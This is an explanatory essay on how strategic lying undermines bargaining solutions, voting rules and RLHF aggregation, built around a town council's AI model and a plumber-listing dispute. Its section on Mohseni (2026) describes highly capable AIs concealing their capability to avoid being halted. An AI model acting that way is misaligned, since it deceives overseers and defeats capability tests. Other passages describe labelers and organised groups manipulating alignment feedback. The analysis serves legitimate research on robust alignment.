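If the residents themselves are to agree to the rules, the council has to ask them what they want. The bargaining solutions that philosophers and AI researchers use to define an ideal agreement assume that the answers are true. When the people answering have a stake in the outcome, these solutions reward several kinds of lie, including the householders' exaggeration about the helpline.

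### Pretending not to mind risk

Suppose shopkeepers and householders have to divide a fixed budget for improving the assistant, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Let $x$ be the shopkeepers' share. Householders value every pound equally, so their utility is $1-x$. Shopkeepers mainly want to be sure of getting something, so their utility is $\sqrt{x}$, and a quarter of the budget is worth half as much to them as all of it. The Nash solution maximises

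$$\sqrt{x}\,(1-x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1-x = 2x$, so shopkeepers get 1/3. If they claim that their utility is linear too, the council maximises $x(1-x)$ instead and gives them 1/2. The lie raises their true utility from 0.58 to 0.71 and lowers the householders' utility from 0.67 to 0.50.

The lie works because $\sqrt{x}$ is concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Once shopkeepers have a modest share, giving them more adds little to the product, so the rest goes to householders. A concave utility function also describes someone who dislikes risk, and these shopkeepers would rather have a guaranteed third of the budget than a coin toss for all of it. In a Nash bargain, people who fear ending up with nothing get less, so they gain by hiding that fear. Gauthier's 1986 rule has the same weakness. Here it equalises the two relative concessions, $1-\sqrt{x}$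 and $x$, which gives shopkeepers 0.38 of the budget if they are honest and 1/2 if they tell the same lie.

More generally, if the utilities are $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$, with exponents above 0 and no greater than 1, the Nash solution gives shopkeepers $a/(a+b)$. This share grows with $a$ whatever householders report, so shopkeepers should always report the highest exponent allowed, which is 1. Yakar Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that in general each party's dominant strategy (one that does best whatever the other party reports) is to declare the least concave utility function that fits its preferences. With a single good, that means both parties claim linear utility and split the good equally. The council would get this equal split whatever the parties' true utilities were, so it did not need the survey.

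According to Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, the result requires that everyone already know how each party ranks the outcomes, so that parties can lie only about the strength of their preferences. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that it also requires the procedure to accept only concave reports, which means that no party can claim to enjoy risk. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie would keep to such reports.

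Without this restriction, there is no longer a dominant strategy. In Gómez's version of the game, a coin toss gives everything to one side if the reports don't fit together in the way the Nash solution requires. His example with two goods gives the same shares as the budget, 1/3 after honest reports and 1/2 after the lie. If the parties may report anything, every split that gives the first party between 1/4 and 1/2 can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own report.

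Whoever commits first can choose among these splits. Householders could say they need three quarters of the budget to get half of their maximum utility. The Nash solution always gives each party at least half of its reported maximum, so any agreement has to give householders three quarters. The remaining quarter gives shopkeepers a utility of 0.5, so they do no worse by accepting it than by forcing a coin toss. Allowing only concave reports would have given shopkeepers half the budget, the best split for them in the range. A rule about which answers a survey accepts can therefore favour one side.

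The plumber rule allows a similar lie, even with only three options. Shopkeepers value the compromise at 6, a gain of 4. If they report 4 instead, a gain of 2, the Nash product of the compromise falls from 12 to 6 and "local firms first" wins with 7. They can do this without changing their ranking, by claiming that the middle option is worth little more than the worst one.

### Several goods and shared rules

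When rankings are also private, parties can lie about what they want as well as how much they want it. They then have no dominant strategy, but lying need not ruin the outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who divide several goods and may report any increasing, concave utility function. He compared the result with a market in which both parties receive equal incomes and prices adjust until they buy all the goods. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, every outcome this market would produce under the parties' true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome when they can lie.

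Kıbrıs extends this to any number of parties, and to any bargaining rule that wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off than they started. He also proves a converse, that if everyone reports linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome is a market outcome under their true utilities. With more than two parties, this requires everyone to prefer having some of every good to lacking any one of them. A planner could then get a respectable result by telling people to report linear utilities, without learning anyone's true utilities.

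An AI's rules resemble a public good such as street lighting more than a private good such as groceries, because everyone gets the same rules. Kıbrıs has a parallel result for public goods, in which each party faces its own price for the good and the prices add up to the cost. This result is more fragile, because an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than necessary if even one party doesn't mind going without its private good. In one of his examples, two parties start with 0.5 units of a private good each and end up producing 0.7 units of the public good, although both would prefer 0.8 by their true utilities. The bargaining rule in that example is contrived, since it hands the decision to one party or the other depending on a single report. The example therefore shows a weakness in the theory but doesn't predict what would happen in practice.

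These results concern only the outcome, but an AI may also keep the reports and use them later. Suppose the assistant concludes from the budget talks that shopkeepers have linear utility, and later has to choose for them between a certain 40% of a new fund and an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. It will gamble, because under linear utility the gamble is worth 0.5 and the certain share 0.4. Under their true utility, the gamble is worth 0.50 and the certain share 0.63. This gives shopkeepers some reason to be honest, but only if they expect the assistant to act for them based on what they said.

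### Claiming a better fallback

Parties can also lie about what they would have without a deal. If both have linear utilities and their disagreement payoffs are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Nash solution maximises $(x-d_1)(1-x-d_2)$, which gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

If neither side has a fallback, the shopkeepers and householders split the budget equally. If the shopkeepers falsely claim a fallback of 0.2, their share rises to 0.6. If the householders also claim 0.2, the split is equal again. But if both sides claim fallbacks of 0.6, the claims add up to 1.2, so no division can satisfy both and each side gets nothing.

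How far a party should exaggerate depends on what the other party claims. If householders claim $d_2$, shopkeepers do best by claiming just under $1-d_2$, because they then receive just under $1-d_2$ of the budget. If householders honestly report 0, shopkeepers could claim just under 1 and take almost everything. In effect, each party's claim becomes a demand for a share of the budget.

To see how much both parties can lose this way, suppose that 0.2 and 0.6 are the only false claims anyone would believe. A party does better by claiming 0.2 than by honestly claiming 0, whatever the other claims, so nobody is honest. A party that claims 0.6 gets 0.7 if the other claims 0.2, and nothing if the other also claims 0.6. In the equilibrium where both parties behave alike, each claims 0.6 with a probability of 40%. Talks then break down 16% of the time, and each party gets 0.42 on average, instead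 of the 0.50 it would get if both were honest.

The council can check some of these claims. It knows the helpline's opening hours and how many calls go unanswered, although it can't see how much householders value a call. It could also set the disagreement point itself, for example by giving the existing helpline the same fixed value for every household. That removes the reward for exaggerating, but it lets the council decide how strong each side's bargaining position is.

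### Private information in any voluntary agreement

Better procedures could make some of these lies unprofitable, but they have limits. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, argue that people who know the other parties' preferences can manipulate any negotiation method that always reaches an efficient settlement. One manipulator is enough when there are two parties, but a few may have to collude when there are more. The result covers methods whose outcome changes smoothly with the reports, including the Nash solution and the single negotiating text, in which a mediator revises a draft in rounds, as at Camp David. They also warn that someone could build software to learn the other side's preferences during a negotiation and exploit them.

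Keeping preferences secret creates a different problem. Suppose an old contract gives a plumbing firm the top place in the assistant's listings, and a householders' association wants to buy the firm out. Each side knows what the place is worth to itself, but knows only a range of possible values for the other. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, from 1983, applies if the two values are independent, the ranges overlap so that nobody can be sure a sale is worthwhile, and both sides care only about their expected gain in money. No procedure can then meet all of these requirements:

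- The sale goes through whenever the buyer values the place more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.
- Each side acts in its own interest, given what it knows.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including months of haggling, because any equilibrium of a complicated procedure has an equivalent in which the parties report their values directly and have no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. Honesty is therefore achievable, but only with lost deals, a subsidy or compulsion.

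The loss may be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best voluntary procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but still achieves 84% of the total possible benefit, because the missed sales are those with the smallest gains.

A sale of one item for money is much simpler than an agreement on an AI's values, and the theorem doesn't carry over automatically to bargains without money. Still, it is a problem for anyone who defines the right values as those the parties would reach by free agreement with no mutual gain left unrealised. Even in this simple case, a procedure that relies on the parties to report what they value can't guarantee such an agreement. A council that wants to capture all the gains must put in money of its own, bind people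 who expect to lose, or find out what people value without relying on their word.

### Overstated complaints

Misstating a fallback doesn't affect Scanlon's test, but if the strongest complaint decides the outcome, each party gains by overstating its burden. These are the burdens under the three plumber rules, measured from each side's best outcome.

| Rule | Burden on shopkeepers | Burden on householders | Strongest complaint |
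|---|---|---|---|
| Local firms first | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Price order with local label | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Price order only | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If everyone answers honestly, the compromise wins, as before. If shopkeepers say that the compromise burdens them by 5, "local firms first" wins instead. Householders can respond by reporting a burden of 7 under both of the rules they like less, which makes "price order only" win. Shopkeepers then have a reason to report a higher burden under that rule, and this escalation has no natural limit.

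Scanlon's test is also open to a lie that has no effect on the Nash solution. Because the test compares one person's burden with another's, householders can change the result by multiplying all their burdens by four. Their burdens of 4 and 2 become 16 and 8, and "price order only" wins with a burden of 6.

Contractualists can reply that the test was never meant to rely on people's own reports of how bad they feel. Scanlon counts generic reasons, the reasons that anyone in a certain position would have, described in general terms. A plumber can object that the rule takes orders away from people who live by local trade, which others can check, but not that he in particular would be heartbroken.

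To apply this, the council might publish a list of burdens with fixed weights: 3 for losing some orders, 4 for paying more for repairs and 6 for losing most new orders. Shopkeepers could no longer choose a number, but they could still argue that they would lose most of their new orders under the compromise. That would raise the strongest complaint against the compromise to 6 and make "local firms first" win. The list is still an improvement because someone can check a claim about lost orders, unlike a claim of heartbreak, against the order books of firms in a town that already uses such a rule.

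The parties therefore compete over how to describe burdens instead. Shopkeepers may ask to add "threatening the survival of the high street" to the list, though this can't be confirmed in advance from any order book. Householders may want to reword "paying more for repairs" as "being steered away from the cheapest plumber". The veil experiments gave some reason to think that such wording matters.

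Fixed weights also lose true information. For a resident whose medical equipment needs a warm room, a delayed boiler repair is far worse than its standard weight reflects. Scanlon's approach allows for this, since illness is a general feature of someone's position. But people will falsely claim to belong to each new category, and with enough categories each resident has their own and can again report whatever burden they like.

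### Asking for values in an interview

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, go further and ask people for their values and the reasons behind them. Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that matter to people for more than practical convenience. Someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend in might check that it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, which expresses a value.

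Participants pick a question that someone might ask a chatbot and say what the chatbot should consider when replying. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews them. If a participant offers a slogan, the interviewer asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. The interview produces a "values card", which has a short title and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card.

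To combine the cards, GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another in a particular context. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority agree, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them, then picks the winning values for each context. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A's support over B also helps D.

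Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on a sample of 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They asked participants about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. The process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. In all, 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and 89.1% felt well represented. After seeing their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their own was fairly placed.

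Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every question relevant to legitimacy. It also seemed to reflect relevant experience. On the abortion question, the value most common among people who had had or considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

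None of this tests resistance to manipulation. Klingefjord and colleagues define a robust target as one that a resourceful third party would find hard to influence. As evidence, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found no correlation between the ratings and participants' later answers on whether their submitted values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that people who open with slogans are no less likely to feel the interview captured their values, but nobody in the study was trying to steer the graph. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave sophisticated bad actors for later work. Participants also had little to gain by lying, because no chatbot was going to adopt the result.

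They do argue that values should be harder to fake than opinions, because a person learns what a value involves only by living by it. This probably makes casual lying harder, but it does less to stop a prepared participant, who can rehearse an answer or have a language model write one. People also have many sincere values and can mention the one that suits their interests. A shopkeeper who says he always asks whether a firm has roots in the community may be telling the truth, but he also has a reason to mention that value rather than another.

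An organised group could influence the result more at the voting stage. Each participant judges three stories, which the software selects by how closely they match the participant's own value. Recruits could therefore submit cards close to the value they want to promote, making them more likely to judge the stories about it. Suppose 15 people judge a story and six of them honestly see a gain in wisdom. If four recruits join them and all say yes, the count goes from 6 out of 15 to 10 out of 19, a majority. If the new arrow runs from the current winner to the group's favourite, PageRank also passes much of the winner's accumulated support to the favourite. These attacks are hypothetical, but they would take few resources to test.

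The organiser's influence is harder to see, because a language model writes the stories and is instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half the participants the same two values in reverse order would help measure this.

The definition of a value also excludes some positions from the start. One participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder. The interview turned this into a value about faith, and the winning card in that part of the graph has the chatbot consider her personal relationship with her faith and her own conscience. Many participants who began with slogans accepted such results. But someone who thinks abortion is murder is making a claim about what is permissible, which the graph can't represent.

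Some disputes are also about who gets what. Klingefjord and colleagues expect their method to produce no answer when one side's gain is the other's loss, and suggest separate personalised models or a vote for such cases. Part of the plumber dispute is like this. Interviewers might find that both sides value honest advice, which would support labelling the local firms, but the council can't work out from that how many orders shopkeepers should lose.

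### Lying about beliefs

People who share control of a machine disagree about facts as well as values, and they can misreport both strategically. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. He proves that if their beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal policy (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) must use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. It must also shift priority over time towards whoever better predicted what the machine would observe.

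In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot can in effect set up a bet between them by giving Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing.

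With other beliefs, a party can gain by lying about them. Suppose Bob is still 90% sure of green, Alice thinks both colours equally likely, and the robot initially gives them equal weight. If both are honest, the robot splits the cake when it looks green. When it looks red, the robot gives Alice the whole cake, because she thought red five times as likely as Bob did. By his own beliefs, Bob expects a payoff of 18. If he pretends to agree with Alice, the robot always splits the cake, and he expects 20. Alice's expected payoff falls from 25 to 20.

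Critch assumes that both people know each other's beliefs, and he lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. He notes that one of them, Alice, might exaggerate her fallback to win a higher priority, or misstate her beliefs to overstate how much the machine's decisions affect her.

A party that can influence what the machine observes can also gain weight by making its own predictions come true. Suppose shopkeepers predict that 70% of residents' requests will be for local firms, and householders predict 30%. Each request for a local firm multiplies the shopkeepers' weight relative to the householders' by 7/3, so five in a row multiply it by about 69. Shopkeepers could send those requests themselves. A council that wants to reward good predictions should therefore use only events that no party can cause.

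### An AI with a fallback of its own

In all these procedures, the AI carries out the agreement but isn't a party to it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses the Nash solution to study bargaining in which one party is an AI with its own goals. Humans may then do badly even if everybody is honest, because bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, and the arrival of a powerful AI can push the humans' payoff below what they had before.

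Suppose utilities are linear in resources and humans had 0.3 of the available resources before the AI arrived. If talks fail, competition leaves humans with 0.1, while the AI can secure 0.6. The Nash solution gives humans 0.25 and the AI 0.75. Each side gains 0.15 over its fallback, but humans end up with less than the 0.3 they had before the AI arrived.

Mohseni asks when humans can avoid this outcome without the AI caring about them. They need leverage, which comes from the AI's dependence on what they supply and from the harm they can do to it. Each is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and the two together must exceed the share of resources that humans need to stay as well off as before. If humans need 0.3, but the AI would lose only 0.2 without their help and another 0.05 from harm they could inflict, it would prefer a breakdown in bargaining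 to any agreement that left them as well off as before. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, and concludes that bargaining can't replace alignment. The assumption is disputable, since people may keep finding new tasks for which AI needs them. Humans would also be no worse off if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching their resources.

Private information makes this bargain harder too. Householders exaggerate their fallback to get better terms, but an AI may do better by hiding how capable it is, if humans would halt it once they knew. In Mohseni's model, highly capable AIs all conceal their capability, whether or not they are aligned, when such AIs are not too common and concealment takes little effort and is likely to succeed. A capability test then can't show which systems are dangerous, and catching an AI hiding its capability is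 no evidence that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone, and recommends binding AI systems to future terms while humans can still refuse to continue.

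## Combining the answers with a rule that resists misreporting

Bargaining solutions reward residents who exaggerate their fallback or hide their fear of risk, so the council may want a rule that lets nobody gain by lying. A theorem from the 1970s shows that few such rules exist. They usually ignore something the council cares about, such as how strongly residents feel.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

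Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Each voter submits a ranking and may rank the options in any order.
- The rankings alone determine a single winner, without any element of chance.
- At least three options can win.
- No voter is a dictator, someone whose first choice wins whatever the others report.
- The rule is strategyproof, so lying never pays.

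The proof starts by supposing that one voter, Ann, changes her ballot and that this changes the winner from $a$ to $b$. If the rule is strategyproof, her old ballot must rank $a$ above $b$, or she could have gained by submitting the new one. Her new ballot must rank $b$ above $a$ for the same reason. So the winner can change from $a$ to $b$ only if Ann moves $b$ from below $a$ to above it. It follows that an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first.

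If every ballot ranks $a$ first and $b$ last, $a$ wins. If we then move $b$ to the top of one ballot after another, $b$ wins by the end, so the winner must switch at some voter's ballot. The rest of the proof rearranges the ballots around a third option to show that this voter gets $a$ whenever she ranks it first, even if everyone else ranks it last. Such a voter exists for every option, and it must be the same person each time, because two people with different first choices can't both get their way.

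The last step fails when there are only two options, and majority voting is strategyproof in that case. A council could therefore narrow the plumber question to two rules and vote, but whoever picked the two rules would have most of the power.

The theorem guarantees only that some voter would gain by lying in some situation, which may be rare or hard to recognise. An and Du (2026) review voting rules trained from data in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. They point out that the theorem still applies to rules trained with deep learning. But designers can measure how often a limited group of attackers succeeds against a trained rule, and can train the rule to resist them.

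### Ways around the theorem

One way out is to ask a question for which only some rankings of the answers make sense. Suppose residents vote on how much more a local firm may charge and still come first in the list, and five of them want 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Their preferences are single-peaked if each has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it in either direction. If so, and the council uses the median, 10%, nobody has a reason to lie. The resident who wants 40% can't raise the result by asking for 100%, and asking for less than 10% would only lower it. If the council used the average, the same resident could raise the result from 15% to 27% by asking for 100%.

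Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked, every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and uses only their favourites is a kind of median. The council may add fixed votes before taking the median. Two extra votes for 0% would lower the result to 5% without giving residents a reason to lie, so the rule doesn't protect against manipulation by the council. Its resistance to misreporting also depends on preferences being single-peaked. A resident who thinks 10% is too little to save any shop might want 40% or, failing that, 0%.

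Another way to prevent misreporting is a random dictatorship, in which the council draws one resident's ballot at random and adopts the first choice on it. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. Gibbard proved in 1977 that this is the only kind of strategyproof lottery if voters may hold any preferences over three or more options and the rule must choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. If half the residents are shopkeepers and half are householders, the lottery over plumber rules is worth 6 on average to shopkeepers and 7 to householders, the same as the compromise. But the lottery would never select the compromise, even if the compromise were worth 8 to both sides.

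Payments are a third possibility. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, people report what each option is worth to them in money. The scheme picks the option with the highest total and charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. The theorem doesn't apply because everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out many rankings of the outcomes.

### RLHF as a vote

AI developers use a voting rule even if they never choose one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of answers, engineers train a reward model on their comparisons, and the AI then learns to write answers that score well. The standard reward model assumes that a labeler prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

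$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Each answer has only one reward, so when labelers disagree, training has to merge their views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that pooling everyone's comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, which scores an answer by how often it would beat a randomly drawn alternative. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the result to older work on ranking tournaments and give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so answers that win more often get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can score every answer independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, and Halpern and colleagues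 describe cases where such a model gives a higher reward to an answer that every labeler thinks is worse.

According to An and Du, Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that this can give labelers a reason to misreport. Suppose three householders and two shopkeepers compare three answers about plumbers, one for each rule. The table gives each answer's average win rate against the other two.

| Answer | Everyone honest | Shopkeepers lie | Householders lie | Both lie |
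|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local firms first | 40% | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Price order with local label | 50% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Price order only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The shopkeepers lie by saying they prefer the labelled list to their true favourite. This makes the labelled list win, which is worth 6 to them instead of 3. (If only one shopkeeper lied, the labelled list would tie with price order.) Householders can defend themselves by claiming to like the labelled list least. But if the shopkeepers are honest, this defence produces the householders' worst outcome, local firms first.

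Whoever generates the answers can also change the result, because an answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. After the shopkeepers' lie, an organiser could add three rewordings of the price-order answer. The labelled list would then win 52% of the time on average, and price order 54%. This can also happen by accident, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, though somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

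Whether the shopkeepers benefit from lying depends on how the AI uses the rewards. So far the AI has always given the answer with the highest reward. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead study an AI that chooses between two answers at a time, with probabilities that depend on their rewards. They assume that the same questions come up in training and in use, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF is then strategyproof, because it serves each person exactly as well, on average, as drawing a random labeler for every question and following that labeler's choice.

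In the plumber example, if all three pairs come up equally often, honest shopkeepers end up 0.4 below what coin tosses would give them. If they lie, they end up 0.8 below, because the AI now rejects their favourite answer whenever the alternative is the labelled list. So the lie hurts them here, although it helps them under the other use of the rewards. The more strongly training pushes the AI towards the highest reward, the more the Borda problem matters.

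Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that noisy labels make pooled RLHF manipulable again. A labeler who slightly prefers one answer, and would honestly pick it 60% of the time, can gain influence by picking it every time.

### What one labeler can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove these incentives. In their model, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, each of $k$ labelers judges $n$ fixed comparisons. Labeler $i$'s reward for answer $a$ in situation $s$ is

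$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a)\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of the answer's features and $\theta_i$ is the labeler's private list of weights. The aim is to find the policy, or way of choosing answers, with the highest average reward across labelers. To lie, a labeler picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would. Strength of preference shows up as consistency: a labeler whose rewards differ by 0.4 picks the better answer 60% of the time, while a difference of 5 means picking it 99% of the time.

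Methods designed for labelers who disagree are easy to manipulate. Suppose answer A scores ½ on each of two features, and answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. With honest reports, a method that maximises total reward picks A, by 1 to ¾. If the first labeler claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so B wins and her true reward rises from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the worst-off labeler's reward.

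The damage can be almost total even if only one labeler lies. Suppose four labelers each put a weight of ¼ on accuracy, and a fifth cares only about cheerful greetings. One possible answer is accurate. The other is inaccurate, has a barely noticeable greeting worth 0.01 to the fifth labeler, and rhymes, which nobody cares about. If the fifth labeler claims to put a weight of 1 on rhyme, and the second answer rhymes slightly better than the first is accurate, the second answer wins. True total welfare drops from about 1 to 0.01.

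This is a worst case that relies on honest labelers having weak preferences. If each of the four had put a weight of ½ on accuracy, their total would have been about 2 and the lie would have failed. The result shows that methods of this kind come with no guarantee, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a typical liar would do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. Their proof turns a vote into an RLHF problem. Each option has its own feature, and each labeler assigns a reward of 1 to their first choice, slightly less than 1 to their second and almost 0 to the rest. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either always follow one labeler (a "dictator") or choose between only two options.

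Suppose five labelers have five different favourites, but all rank the same option second and value it almost as much. That option gives them a total value of nearly 5, whereas following any one labeler gives about 1. Picking the labeler at random doesn't help, because the shared second choice is still never chosen. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either, because the loss remains even with perfect information about everyone's preferences.

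### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making an extra assumption about what the AI can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

1. For each labeler, find the weights that best explain that labeler's comparisons. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of other weights that fit the data nearly as well. The set shrinks as the labeler answers more comparisons.
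3. Pick one list of weights from each labeler's set and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever plausible median is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 stops the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. This gives some protection against Goodhart's curse.

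The added assumption is that the features the AI can achieve on average form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so the AI can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best policy for a given list of weights then sets each feature to its maximum if the weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative, so only the signs matter. If the median reported weight has the same sign as a labeler's true weight, she already gets what she wants on that feature. If it has the opposite sign, reporting a more extreme weight on her own side doesn't change the median's sign. Reporting honestly is therefore her best strategy, at least when the algorithm knows the reported weights exactly.

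Many real choices involve trade-offs that break this assumption. Suppose the labelled list of plumbers scores ½ on saving money and ½ on supporting local trade, while price order scores ¾ and 0. Three residents have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (2, 0.8) on the two features. The medians are 1 and 0.8, so the labelled list wins by 0.9 to 0.75. The first resident slightly prefers price order, by 0.75 to 0.7. If she reports a weight of 2 on saving money, the medians become 2 and 0.8, and price order wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Exaggerating works again because the choice now involves a trade-off between saving money and supporting local trade.

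Even with a hyperrectangle, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$'s gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the number of features. The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large when the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the AI might adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound if coverage stays the same. Labelers can't affect their own coverage, but whoever chooses the comparisons can.

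If labelers are honest, or follow a dominant strategy, average welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers. Ignoring the logarithm, a council that went from 10 labelers to 100 would need 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to stop it growing, or 1,000 times as many in total.

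The first term requires the median to approach the mean as more labelers join. The proof treats labelers' weights as independent draws from a distribution without long tails, but that isn't enough. If 60% of the population has a weight of −0.1 and 40% has a weight of 1, the median stays near −0.1 and the mean near 0.34, however many people the council recruits. The bound needs a further condition, such as weights being spread symmetrically around their average. Without one, a larger council may never bring the algorithm close to the best policy.

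The algorithm also needs a record of which labeler made each comparison, so it can't run on anonymous pooled data. The guarantee covers labelers who answer consistently with one false list of weights, but not those who answer honestly most of the time and reverse a few chosen labels.

### Five residents and one setting

A small example shows what we lose by using the median. Suppose the assistant has a setting $z$ for how prominently it lists emergency repairs, from −1 (hidden) to 1 (at the top). Five residents act as labelers, and each gets a welfare of $z$ times their weight, which must be in the range from −1 to 1. Three find the listings mildly annoying and have a weight of −0.1. The other two need heated rooms for medical reasons and have a weight of 1.

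| Rule | Reports | Chosen setting | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Honest | 1 | 0.34 |
| Average | First three report −1 | −1 | −0.34 |
| Median | Honest | −1 | −0.34 |
| Randomly drawn labeler | Honest | 1 with probability 40%, otherwise −1 | −0.07 |
| VCG payments | Honest | 1 | 0.34 |

With honest reports, the average is 0.34, so the assistant puts emergency repairs at the top. If one of the first three residents reports −1 instead, the average is still positive, at 0.16. If two of them do, it falls to −0.02 and the assistant hides the listings. If the assistant uses the median, it hides them even when everyone reports honestly. The median removes the motive to exaggerate because it doesn't reflect how much the other two residents need the listings.

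On a single setting like this, the median gives the same result that averaging would give if everyone exaggerated as much as possible. Its advantage is that honest people don't lose to liars. Suppose instead that four residents have a weight of 0.2 and a fifth has a weight of −0.1. The fifth can turn the average negative by reporting −1, which lowers mean welfare from 0.14 to −0.14. The median stays at 0.2 whatever she reports.

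The council could look for another sign of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues mention research suggesting that the time labelers spend on a comparison carries information about the strength of their preferences. But labelers who know that their speed counts can change it.

### Drawing a labeler at random

A random dictatorship does better than the median in this example, because the two residents with strong preferences get their way 40% of the time. The town wouldn't have to hold a lottery, because Wojtowicz and colleagues proved in August 2026 that one trained model can give everyone the same expected welfare, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. The model's randomness replaces the draw, so the assistant would put emergency repairs at the top in 40% of conversations and hide them in the rest. Two residents with the same question could get different answers,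 which a council might find hard to defend.

Random dictatorship and majority voting on each question both belong to a family of strategyproof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. Under these rules, each question the AI will face is a choice between two answers. People say which answer they prefer, and one more vote for an answer never makes the AI less likely to give it. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the side a person takes counts.

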